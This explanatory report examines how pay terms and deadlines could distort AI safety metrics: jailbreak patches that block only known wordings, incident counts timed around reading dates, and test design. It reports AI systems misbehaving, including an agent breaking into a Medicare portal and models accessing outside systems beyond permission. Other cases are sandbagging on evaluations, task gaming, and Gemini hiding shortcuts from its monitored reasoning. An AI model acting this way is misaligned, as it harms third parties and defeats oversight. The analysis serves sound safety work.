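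The difficulty of the cases alone doesn't seem to explain why drugs approved near the deadline had more problems. Doubtful drugs can take longer to review than obviously good ones, but the comparison group also included drugs that missed their deadline. Those took even longer, so they should have had at least as many problems if difficulty were the whole explanation. The bunching of approvals near the deadline is less open to doubt, since there is no medical reason for so many reviews to finish in the same few weeks of the review period.

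FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal. They argued that the study had misclassified some drugs, and that after correcting the errors, the link between late approval and safety problems was no longer statistically significant. Carpenter and his co-authors revised their data and replied that the association remained. With so few withdrawals, reclassifying a handful of drugs can change the result substantially, which helps explain how the two sides could defend different conclusions from nearly the same records.

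*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 paper by Carpenter and three other political scientists, again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before the deadline. Records from the FDA's outside advisory committees suggested a possible reason, that the deadline cut into the discussion at the end of a review, when reviewers and outside experts weigh their remaining doubts.

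## What do AI companies tie pay and contracts to now?

The pay terms that large AI companies have published mostly reward growth, a rising share price and staying in the job. Microsoft comes closest to paying for safety, because a tenth of its chief executive's target bonus depends on how well he handles cybersecurity. Cybersecurity overlaps with AI safety, since a thief could steal a model and strip out its safeguards. But AI safety also covers harm that involves no break-in, such as a model giving a customer instructions for a weapon.

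### Microsoft's security bonus

In May 2024, a year after Chinese hackers had read American officials' email on its servers, Microsoft announced that its senior leaders' pay would partly depend on progress with security plans and milestones. The terms first applied to the bonus for fiscal 2025 (July 2024 to June 2025).

Microsoft explained the result in its 2025 proxy statement, the document that a listed company sends to shareholders before their annual meeting. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, had a target bonus of three times his salary, or $7.5 million. The company's revenue and operating income determined 70 per cent of it, and the board's opinion of his work in three areas determined the other 30 per cent. If each *s* is a score as a share of target, the bonus in millions of dollars was

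7.5 × (0.35 *s*(revenue) + 0.35 *s*(income) + 0.10 *s*(security) + 0.10 *s*(product) + 0.10 *s*(culture)).

| Part of the bonus | Weight | Score for fiscal 2025 | Amount (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 35% | 95.81% | 2.52 |
| Operating income | 35% | 138.18% | 3.63 |
| Security | 10% | 140% | 1.05 |
| Product, customers and stakeholders | 10% | 160% | 1.20 |
| Culture | 10% | 155% | 1.16 |
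| Total | 100% | 127.40% | 9.56 |

The published figures for the two financial scores fit a formula that gives 50 per cent for the minimum result, 100 per cent for the target and 200 per cent for the maximum, and rises in a straight line between those points. For example, revenue of $289.18 billion was 91.6 per cent of the way from the minimum of $273.20 billion to the target of $290.64 billion, so the score was 50 + 0.916 × 50, or 95.8 per cent.

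Microsoft's explanation of the security score contains no such scale. The board used its discretion to settle on 140 out of a possible 200, and listed its reasons. Nadella had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to work on security, set up a programme with European governments and helped more than 700 rural American hospitals with their defences. The board also credited him with "quantifiable progress" in six areas, such as monitoring for threats, but didn't give the quantities. Most of these reasons describe effort, and none is about how many attacks succeeded or how long repairs took.

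Discretion makes some kinds of gaming harder. If Nadella's staff rushed a repair planned for July into June, no formula would pay him for it, and the board could ignore the repair. But a well-presented list of achievements may sway the board, and shareholders can't check whether 140 was a fairer score than 110.

Some signs suggest that the board scores executives from a general impression. Nadella's average score in the three discretionary areas was 151.67 per cent in both fiscal 2024, when security wasn't one of them, and fiscal 2025, when it was. The finance chief, the head of sales and the company's president have very different jobs, but in each year all three received the same overall discretionary score. They may have done equally well, but separate measurements would rarely agree so closely.

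The security score also has little effect on pay. Ten more points would have earned Nadella another $75,000, about as much as he would have gained from an extra billion dollars of revenue when revenue is below the target. The whole security payment was about 1 per cent of his package for the year, which Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft nominates Stripe's Collison to its board and trims Nadella's pay*, puts at $96.4 million.

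Security had a much larger effect on Nadella's pay the year before, when it had no category of its own. Under the formula and the board's scores, his bonus for fiscal 2024 would have been $10.66 million. He proposed a smaller one because cybersecurity threats had made changes necessary, and the board paid him $5.2 million, according to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024). He lost $5.46 million, more than three times the $1.5 million that a perfect security score could have earned him a year later. But the cut applied only to his cash bonus, and his share award for the year had a target value of $50 million. A board also can't count on every executive to request a cut.

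Nadella's pay package fell by about 6 per cent to $90.6 million for fiscal 2026. Constantin links the lower cash bonus to a 5 per cent fall in revenue from Xbox games and services, not to security.

### Paying for the spread of AI

Most of Nadella's pay comes in shares, and Microsoft sets the number by sales growth and the share price. In fiscal 2025, cloud computing made up 70 per cent of the growth score, consumer services 15 per cent and Xbox 15 per cent. After three years, the company multiplies the average growth score by between 0.75 and 1.5, depending on how its shareholders' returns compare with those at other large American companies. For the award that ended in June 2025, the growth score was 107.68 per cent and the multiplier was 1.5, so he received 161.52 per cent of the target number of shares.

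Microsoft said it had chosen its 2024 growth measures to reflect "a significant business shift to AI". The cash bonus also rewards AI adoption. The board gave Nadella, the chief executive, a product score of 160 per cent, partly because the company's Copilot assistants had passed 100 million monthly users and more than 70,000 customers were using its platform for building AI applications. AI safety has no number or category of its own, and the board mentioned responsible AI only briefly, under culture, alongside recycling and clean water.

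Executives may keep pay they have already received even if a security failure is discovered later. Microsoft's clawback policy lets it recover pay after misconduct or a correction to its accounts. A breach in 2027 that exploited a weakness from fiscal 2025 wouldn't necessarily involve either.

### Share awards at Anthropic and SpaceX

Anthropic had to disclose its executives' pay before it listed its shares in November 2026. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) quotes the prospectus as stating that "each co-founder is paid equal compensation". The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, each earn a salary of $1.4 million. In 2026 each also received about 1.4 million options to buy shares and 2.9 million restricted share units, which are promises of one share each. The units turn into shares in quarterly instalments over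 several years after the listing, as long as the holder is still at the company.

Reuters' *Anthropic's Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026) also describes units that depend partly on staying at the company and partly on the listing. The conditions in these two accounts don't include a safety figure. The siblings' total pay was not quite equal in 2025, at $18 million for Dario and $16.4 million for Daniela, according to Reuters.

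Anthropic's founders probably have little reason to lift the share price just for a vesting date. If the 2.9 million units vested evenly over four years, about 184,000 would vest each quarter, and a founder who sold them at once would gain $184,000 for each extra dollar on that day's share price. But each founder already holds at least 231 million shares, which would take a long time to sell, so a one-day rise in the price does little for them. An employee who has few other shares and sells each instalment as it arrives has more reason to care about the price on the vesting date.

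Anthropic relies on control of its board, as well as pay, to limit commercial pressure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated public purpose. A separate trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company, and the trust's special shares carry voting rights but no claim on profits. The founders' own company holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on other shareholder matters.

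This arrangement gives people who shouldn't profit from a rising share price the power to choose most of the board. It doesn't pay anyone for a safety score, and the directors they choose may still approve large share awards. The founders and staff also still gain when the price rises.

SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, gave its chief executive, Elon Musk, 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards before it listed its shares in June 2026. Both awards depend on the company reaching certain market values. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centres in space. Gerut estimates the awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion if Musk meets all the goals.

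Gerut describes no safety condition on these awards. A serious accident involving one of xAI's models could still cost Musk money by lowering SpaceX's market value, but only if investors learned of it and expected it to hurt the business. Harm that fell entirely on other people might not affect the awards.

### OpenAI and Google

As a private company, OpenAI doesn't have to send shareholders a detailed pay statement like the one Microsoft publishes, but one of its past pay terms bore directly on safety. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents threatened departing employees with the loss of vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and OpenAI dropped the terms.

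Like a bonus for zero reported injuries, the threat gave people a financial reason to keep quiet about problems. It could also discourage the people who knew most about a safety figure from disputing it in public. The terms didn't depend on any safety score, so they aren't evidence that staff had distorted one.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has long tied part of chief executive Sundar Pichai's share awards to how its shareholder returns compare with those of other large American companies. As with SpaceX's awards, a safety failure affects that part of his pay only if it affects the share price.

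### A contract that turned on artificial general intelligence

Microsoft and OpenAI used to have a contract in which billions of dollars could depend on a judgement about AI capability rather than safety. The judgement was whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. There is no agreed test for AGI.

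Under terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI and an independent panel of experts confirmed it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end upon that confirmation or in 2030, whichever came first.

This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. If OpenAI owed $5 billion for each year of revenue, a finding one year earlier would have saved it $5 billion, even if its models were exactly the same. The panel limited OpenAI's ability to decide for itself whether it had reached AGI, but OpenAI could still choose when to declare it, much as the job-training centres chose when to close a file.

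OpenAI and Microsoft removed this incentive in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, so neither company can change how long they last by arguing about whether a model counts as AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032.

### Promises with dates

Anthropic also sets itself dated safety goals. Since February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models, has included a public roadmap of planned safety work. Anthropic presents these as goals rather than firm commitments, and it grades its own progress.

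Outsiders can compare the roadmap with what Anthropic later does, but Anthropic sets the goals, picks the dates and grades the results. A team that is behind schedule could rush to finish by the deadline, or the company could decide that partial work was enough. These are inferences from how people behave under other targets, not documented problems with the roadmap. The temptation would be stronger if managers' bonuses depended on the grades, but the roadmap doesn't tie pay to them.

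The White House accord of September 2026 sets deadlines for six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and must also form internal safety teams by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Microsoft, which has the most explicit security bonus of the companies described here, isn't one of the six.

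These deadlines cover what the companies set up, not how safe their models are. A company can meet the first one by signing a contract with an auditor on 30 December, before the auditor has examined anything. It may also have to agree on the audit's scope a month before the standards for internal controls are due. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a date breaks a public promise but doesn't automatically owe money. Companies therefore have less reason to game the dates than they would if a large bonus depended on them, but a company may still prefer an auditor who can start quickly to one who would ask harder questions.

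## How could an AI safety metric be gamed or timed?

There appears to be no documented case linking a bonus to a distorted AI safety figure. Hardly any of the pay terms that AI companies have published depend on such a figure, so there has been little opportunity for one. A company that caught its staff distorting a figure for a bonus would also have little reason to announce it. Half a dozen employees of Uber's self-driving unit told Business Insider that the unit's head wanted to show the company's new chief executive impressive numbers, such as miles driven. They were describing pressure to make a number look good, but miles driven measures activity rather than safety.

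Researchers have documented that some AI safety figures can improve while the model gets no safer. A company might pay for a low attack success rate, a low number of incidents, a high share of known safety problems fixed, or a dangerous-abilities score under a limit.

### Blocking a wording or fixing a weakness

Suppose a company tests its model on the same 1,000 adversarial prompts every quarter, and 60 succeed, an attack success rate of 6 per cent. The safety team earns a bonus if the rate is below 2 per cent on 31 December. Its engineers can read the 60 prompts, and they write patches that block 45 of them. The other 15 still succeed, so the rate falls to 1.5 per cent and the company pays the bonus.

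The patches block only the 45 wordings, so someone who asks for the same thing in different words still gets it. If the company wrote 1,000 fresh prompts using the same kinds of attack, about 60 would succeed, the same as before the patches. If the engineers had trained the model to refuse the underlying requests, the rate would have fallen on both the original test and the fresh prompts.

| What the team did | Successes on the 1,000 known prompts | Expected successes on 1,000 fresh prompts |
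|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60 |
| Blocked 45 wordings | 15 | 60 |
| Fixed the weaknesses behind those 45 | 15 | 15 |

Random variation is unlikely to hide the difference between the patches and the real repair. With 1,000 fresh prompts and a true rate of 6 per cent, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 0.75 percentage points, so a result as low as 1.5 per cent would be extremely unlikely. Even with 200 prompts, about 12 would succeed after the patches and 3 after the real repair. But the company has to write those prompts and keep them from the team.

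Most patches would fall somewhere in between, because a model trained to refuse one wording often becomes warier of similar ones. If the patches also stop a share *g* of fresh versions of the 45 attacks, the rate on fresh prompts is, in per cent,

6 − 4.5*g*.

When *g* is one third, the rate on fresh prompts has fallen from 6 to 4.5 per cent, but the company's test shows 1.5.

Blocking known wordings still helps, since many attackers copy prompts they find online. Suppose a fifth of real attacks use wordings from the company's list and the rest use new ones. If the patches do nothing against new wordings, the overall success rate falls from 6 to 5.1 per cent. The team has made the model slightly safer but collected a bonus meant for a much bigger improvement.

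Patches are also quicker. Blocking a wording might take an hour, while fixing the underlying weakness might take weeks, including time to check that the model still answers innocent questions. A team still at 6 per cent on 20 December therefore has time only to patch.

The company can also lower the rate by changing how many tries each attack gets. If every try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

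1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 1.5 per cent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 78 per cent chance of getting through. A company that cut the number of tries allowed per prompt from ten to one would report a lower rate for the same model. Real tries aren't fully independent, because some requests fail however often someone repeats them, so the formula probably overstates how much persistence helps.

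Some gains in resistance to attack clearly come from more than blocking known attacks. Red-teamers at the UK government's AI Security Institute attack advanced models to find their weaknesses, including any "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly 40-fold, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025. These testers invent new attacks as they go, so it is hard for a model to resist them by memorising old ones. They still got past every system they tested, so attacks came to take more effort but remained possible. If a company paid bonuses on this measure and hired its own testers, it would have a reason to hire slow ones.

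### Incidents that come to light after the reading date

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had been asked to research medical spending, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August and that the company emailed Services Australia, the responsible agency, on 10 September. The government had made the breach public by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported it.

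Whether a count includes this breach depends on the reading date and on which event the rule counts.

| Reading date in 2026 | Had happened | OpenAI had documented it | OpenAI had notified Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Yes | No | No |
| 31 August | Yes | Yes | No |
| 30 September | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A mid-year count of notified incidents would have omitted the breach, although it had happened 11 days earlier. Nothing suggests that anyone's pay affected these dates. OpenAI says it found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing older records after a different incident in July. It wanted to give the agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and it now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

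For someone designing a bonus, 31 August is a more worrying reading date than 30 June. On 30 June the company hadn't found the breach, so it couldn't have reported it. By 31 August it had known about the breach for at least 19 days, but a rule that counts notifications would still not have counted it. A bonus based on that count would give people at the company a reason to let an investigation run past the reading date. Outsiders would find this hard to challenge, because it is often sensible to finish an investigation before announcing its results.

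The definition of an incident also leaves room to game the count. Before it broke into the Medicare portal, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. A rule could count one incident or two. It could also count only incidents in which the agent reached personal records, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that this happened here.

A count of incidents also depends on how hard the company looks for them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its models' work and found three cases in which a model had got into outside companies' systems without permission during security tests. In August it found a fourth case, dating from January, in a set of records that search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity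 incidents* (2026). A count for the first half of the year would have been three if read on 31 July and four if read on 9 September. The larger search made the figure more believable, but a bonus tied to a low count would have given staff a reason not to run it.

Suppose a company has ten incidents one year and finds 30 per cent of them, so it reports three. The next year it has eight and finds 75 per cent, so it reports six. Its reported count has doubled even though its models have become safer, because it has become much better at detecting incidents. The easiest way for a company to lower its count is to learn about fewer incidents, just as an employer's injury count falls when workers don't report their injuries. To show a real fall, the company could run the same search over both years' records, use the same definition of an incident, and divide each year's count by the amount of work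 its agents did.

### Closing the easy problems

Safety teams often keep a list of recorded problems, called findings, and mark each one closed after dealing with it. Suppose a team gets a bonus for closing 80 per cent of its findings by the end of the year, and its list has 20 serious findings and 80 minor ones, such as a confusing warning message. The team could earn the bonus by closing only the minor findings, whereas spending the year on the 20 serious ones would make the product much safer but score only 20 per cent.

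Adding easy findings also raises the share. If a team has closed 60 out of 100 findings, it can record 100 trivial problems, fix them in an afternoon and report 160 out of 200, which is 80 per cent. It can also stop recording new problems in December, so that nothing it discovers that month counts as open on the 31st. Or it can close a finding because nobody could reproduce the problem, then reopen it in January.

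Giving more weight to serious findings helps, but it puts pressure on whoever rates the findings to rate them as less serious. If each serious finding counts as ten minor ones, the team that closed only the 80 minor findings scores 80 out of 280, or 29 per cent. Downgrading all 20 serious findings to minor would bring the score back to 80 per cent without any more repairs. A closed finding is a real gain if someone other than the person who made the repair tries the original attack and several variations, and none of them works.

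The company may also control which problems get onto the list. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report on its own models. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions and expects different terms in future. But if executives earned a bonus for closing the problems that outsiders publish, a veto would let them keep a problem off the list instead of fixing it.

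### A low score for dangerous abilities

AI companies test whether a model could give serious help with dangerous tasks such as making a biological weapon, and they set thresholds above which a model needs stronger safeguards. A team's bonus might depend on the model scoring below such a threshold. A careless test would then help the team, because it can miss some of what the model can do and so produce a lower score.

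Suppose a model has a one in five chance of completing a dangerous laboratory-planning task. Tested once, it scores 20 per cent on average. If testers give it ten independent tries and count the task as completed when any try succeeds, the score is 89 per cent. Better instructions, software tools and expert help can raise it further. If the threshold is 50 per cent, the same model can pass or fail depending on how hard the testers work. A real safety improvement would hold up under thorough testing. For instance, if the company had left the dangerous material out of the training data, skilled testers with good tools and plenty of time might still be unable to get the model to do the task.

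The company can also move the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated two of the company's own thresholds, one for models that automate AI research and one for models that help develop novel biological and chemical weapons. A company can have good reasons to do this, because a threshold written before anyone had seen a capable model may turn out to be vague or in the wrong place. But a bonus for staying below a threshold would give the people who revise it a financial interest in raising it.

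A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, in which case the safety team could earn its bonus on a false score without doing anything dishonest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on deliberate underperformance in its assessment of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

### When the model recognises the test

A test score is a good guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be under evaluation. This does not show that it believed it was being tested, or that it behaved differently as a result.

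Anthropic's own measurements relate more closely to behaviour. In its audits, an investigator uses tools that read some of the model's internal activity, and a second model then judges whether awareness of being tested influenced a specific choice. The judge found such a link in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

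The size could matter a great deal. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 per cent of tasks when it believes it is in a test and in 5 per cent when it doesn't. If it believes this in 96 per cent of test tasks, the measured rate is

0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 5 = 1.16 per cent.

If it believes the same in only 10 per cent of real tasks, the rate in real use is

0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 5 = 4.6 per cent,

about four times as high. All the rates in this calculation are hypothetical. The direction could also be the opposite, because a model may be more reckless in what it takes to be a simulation. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a mistake in the setup had connected it to the real internet.

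There is evidence that some models adjust to the grader. *Why do models task game* investigates why models collect credit for a task without doing what the user wanted. For one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, the likelihood of doing this depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability, and whether it would get points for partial success. A sales team's behaviour depends on similar things, but when a company pays for a safety score, the model could distort the result even if all the engineers were honest.

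### Fewer admitted shortcuts, more hidden ones

The clearest example of a misleading improvement comes from a Google training run. Models often write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of trouble. One such sign is a plan to take a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. In this run, Google mistakenly let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

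According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the model's answers that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more common over the same training run. A manager who counted only mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The penalised run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

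This result did not require a bonus for anyone at Google, because the training process itself rewarded the model for a low count of admitted shortcuts, much as a zero-injury bonus rewards workers for a low count of reported injuries. If an AI company paid its engineers for the same low count, they too would have an incentive to keep it low, and could do so by keeping a penalty that Google treated as a mistake.

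More recent models may cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That would be a gain if it holds for shortcuts the models don't mention. A count based on what the models did is more useful than one based on what they wrote because it can include those shortcuts.

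Companies have also shaped test results by choosing which version of a model to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released its Llama 4 models. The organisation that runs the ranking disputed parts of the paper. If 27 versions are equally good and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 4 points too high. Meta then promoted Llama 4 with the high ranking of an experimental version, which was tuned for conversation and differed from the one people could download. This is a documented case from AI, but the ranking measures popularity, not safety.

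### When the launch date is the reading date

For many AI safety tests, the date that matters is the launch, when the company has to decide whether the results are good enough. If the marketing department has already announced that date, any serious problem testers find could delay it. Cutting the testing time makes the model look safer because testers find fewer problems.

Suppose a particular flaw takes testers 100 hours to find on average, and they are equally likely to find it in any hour. Their chance of finding it within *t* hours is

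1 − e^(−*t*/100).

The chance of finding the flaw is 33 per cent in 40 hours, one person's working week, and 98 per cent in 400 hours. A clean report after a week is therefore weak evidence that the flaw isn't there.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date its leaders had set. Some safety staff felt pressured to hurry. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

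The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from several months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. This could be right. If automation makes the search ten times faster, testers can find as much in 40 hours as they used to find in 400. But automated tests are best at finding kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of, and finding a new kind may still require a person with time to explore.

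The newspaper also reported that some tests covered earlier versions of a model instead of the one the company released. OpenAI said these versions were basically identical to the final ones. Small late changes often don't affect safety, but a score from an earlier version can't show whether a particular change did.

Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that Google published its safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that an expert on AI governance called the document "meager" and "worrisome". The campaign group PauseAI argues in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the release broke promises Google had made to governments in 2024. Before the document appeared, Google had told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model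 for safety. The late document doesn't prove that the testing was late, but it meant that people were using the model for weeks before outsiders could check the results.

None of these reports links a shortened test to anyone's bonus. By inference, the pressure to shorten tests would be greatest at a company that paid its product managers for launching by the end of a quarter and its safety team for a clean result on the same day, because a short test would help both groups get paid.

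The companies have since changed their public position. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September 2026 and said they would put safety ahead of growth, even at a cost. AISI also tests some models before their release, so the developer's own staff aren't always the only testers. A slower pace gives testers more time only if the company waits for their results before it sets the launch date.

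## Can the reading be made harder to game?

A company can keep its pay rules and change how it takes the reading, most simply by averaging readings over the year. Suppose the safety team in the hypothetical case switches on a very strict filter for the last week of December, which raises its score by five points. A reading on 31 December rises by all five points, but an average of 52 weekly readings rises by only 5/52, or about 0.1, which hardly justifies a week of customer complaints. The Basel Committee proposed replacing banks' year-end balances with averages for the same reason.

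Averaging also rewards early repairs, so a team that does little until the autumn can't make up for it by working harder at the end of the year. A repair worth three points adds three to a year-end reading whether the team finishes it in March or in December. It adds about 2.5 points to the year's average if the team finishes on 1 March, but only 0.25 if it finishes on 1 December.

Averaging does not correct a distortion that stays the same all year. If graders wrongly pass three prompts in every hundred each week, the average is three points too high. If workers hide a third of their injuries, the recorded rate is a third too low over any window. An average also leaves out whatever nobody records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons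 did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. There is no sign that anyone's pay played a part, but a weekly count of what the filters caught would have missed all of those exchanges, however many weeks were averaged.

Short lapses also barely change a yearly average. If a faulty update lowers the score by 20 points for one week, the average falls by only 0.4 points, so a company that uses an average should also report its worst week.

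### Dates and questions the team can't predict

Reading the score once, in a week picked at random, takes less work than reading it 52 times. A one-week boost has a 1 in 52 chance of counting, so it raises the expected score by the same 0.1 point. But luck affects a single reading more. If each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in the average of 52 readings has a standard deviation of only about 0.3. The date also has to stay secret until the test starts, because a team could switch on a strict filter in minutes.

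Schools have exploited a known test date by punishing low-scoring students more harshly around it, since a student who is suspended on test day can't lower the school's results. *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (Figlio, 2005) compared punishments in 41,803 incidents for which a school suspended two students. Schools tended to punish the lower-scoring student more harshly throughout the year, but the gap grew substantially during the testing window, and only in the grades that took the tests.

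Keeping the questions secret is a separate decision, and it can backfire. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares it to hiding police on a road. Drivers who are told where the police are slow down there and speed everywhere else. When the positions are secret, drivers slow down everywhere if the risk of a fine is high enough. If the risk is too low, they speed everywhere, and the police would have done better to announce a position.

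The same calculation applies to a safety test that covers 50 of 500 known kinds of attack. Suppose fixing one kind takes work that the team values at $300, and the team loses $2,000 of its bonus for each tested kind it hasn't fixed. If the company announces which 50 it will test, the team fixes only those. If the company keeps them secret, each kind has a one in ten chance of being tested, so leaving it unfixed costs the team $200 on average. That is less than the $300 for fixing it, so the team fixes nothing. If the test stays secret but the penalty rises to $5,000 for each kind, the average cost is $500 and the team fixes all 500.

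Secret tests therefore suit teams that find the work fairly easy or have a lot to lose. Lazear concludes that for students who find learning hard, it is better to announce exactly what the test requires. Someone with few resources for monitoring may also do better to concentrate them. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) show in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that police who want to minimise crime may do best with random bursts of intense surveillance. This suggests that an evaluator with limited time might test one randomly chosen AI product thoroughly instead of ten superficially.

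In AI, the usual way to keep questions secret is a held-out test, which the people being judged never see. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it drew partly on preliminary results from several of its own unreleased evaluations. Anthropic's engineers could hardly have trained the model on tests they didn't have. A held-out test can also reveal that a model was trained on a known test, just as fresh prompts can reveal that a patch blocks only known wordings.

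Secret tests can leak. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* describes research by Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt on teachers who cheat when test scores matter more, for example by getting an exam before the test date. An AI test may leak without any theft, because evaluators have to send their prompts to the model, and a company that runs the model on its own computers can keep a copy. Evaluators can replace the prompts after each reading or get the company to stop logging them.

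### Uncertain weights

A company can publish its tests without revealing how much each one counts. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, modelled an employee who does two jobs and knows which she finds easier, while the company doesn't. If the company publishes a linear pay formula, she puts too much of her effort into the easier job. Even letting employees choose among several such formulas can't get all of them to work on both jobs, whichever job they find easier. They propose that the company write two formulas with different weights, pick one at random, and tell her which only after she has done the work.

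Suppose one formula pays the safety team $3,000 for each point gained on attack resistance and $1,000 for each point gained on speed of repair, and the other pays the reverse. A team that gains ten points on attack resistance and none on speed of repair gets either $30,000 or $10,000. If it gains five on each, it gets $20,000 under both formulas. The average payment is $20,000 either way, so a team that dislikes risk will spread its work more evenly, while a team that doesn't mind risk has no reason to.

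A random scheme exposes people to extra risk, and the company has to compensate them for it. Ederer and his co-authors show that for any random scheme there is a published one that produces the same total effort with less risk, so randomness is worthwhile only if the company gains more from balanced effort than it pays for the risk. Randomness isn't worthwhile if the company already knows which job the employee prefers, if she barely minds risk, or if the company doesn't much need both jobs done. It works well when she only slightly prefers one job, or when she strongly dislikes risk and the company can measure both jobs accurately. At an AI company, engineers whose shares are worth millions may not care which of two modest bonuses they get.

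People may also stop trying if the rules look arbitrary, or they may suspect the board picked the formula after seeing the scores. The board could avoid that suspicion by drawing the formula at the start of the year and leaving it in a sealed envelope with an outsider.

### The Gujarat experiment

Secret dates and questions help little if the team grades its own test. The best evidence on who should do the measuring comes from a two-year experiment involving polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

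Factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

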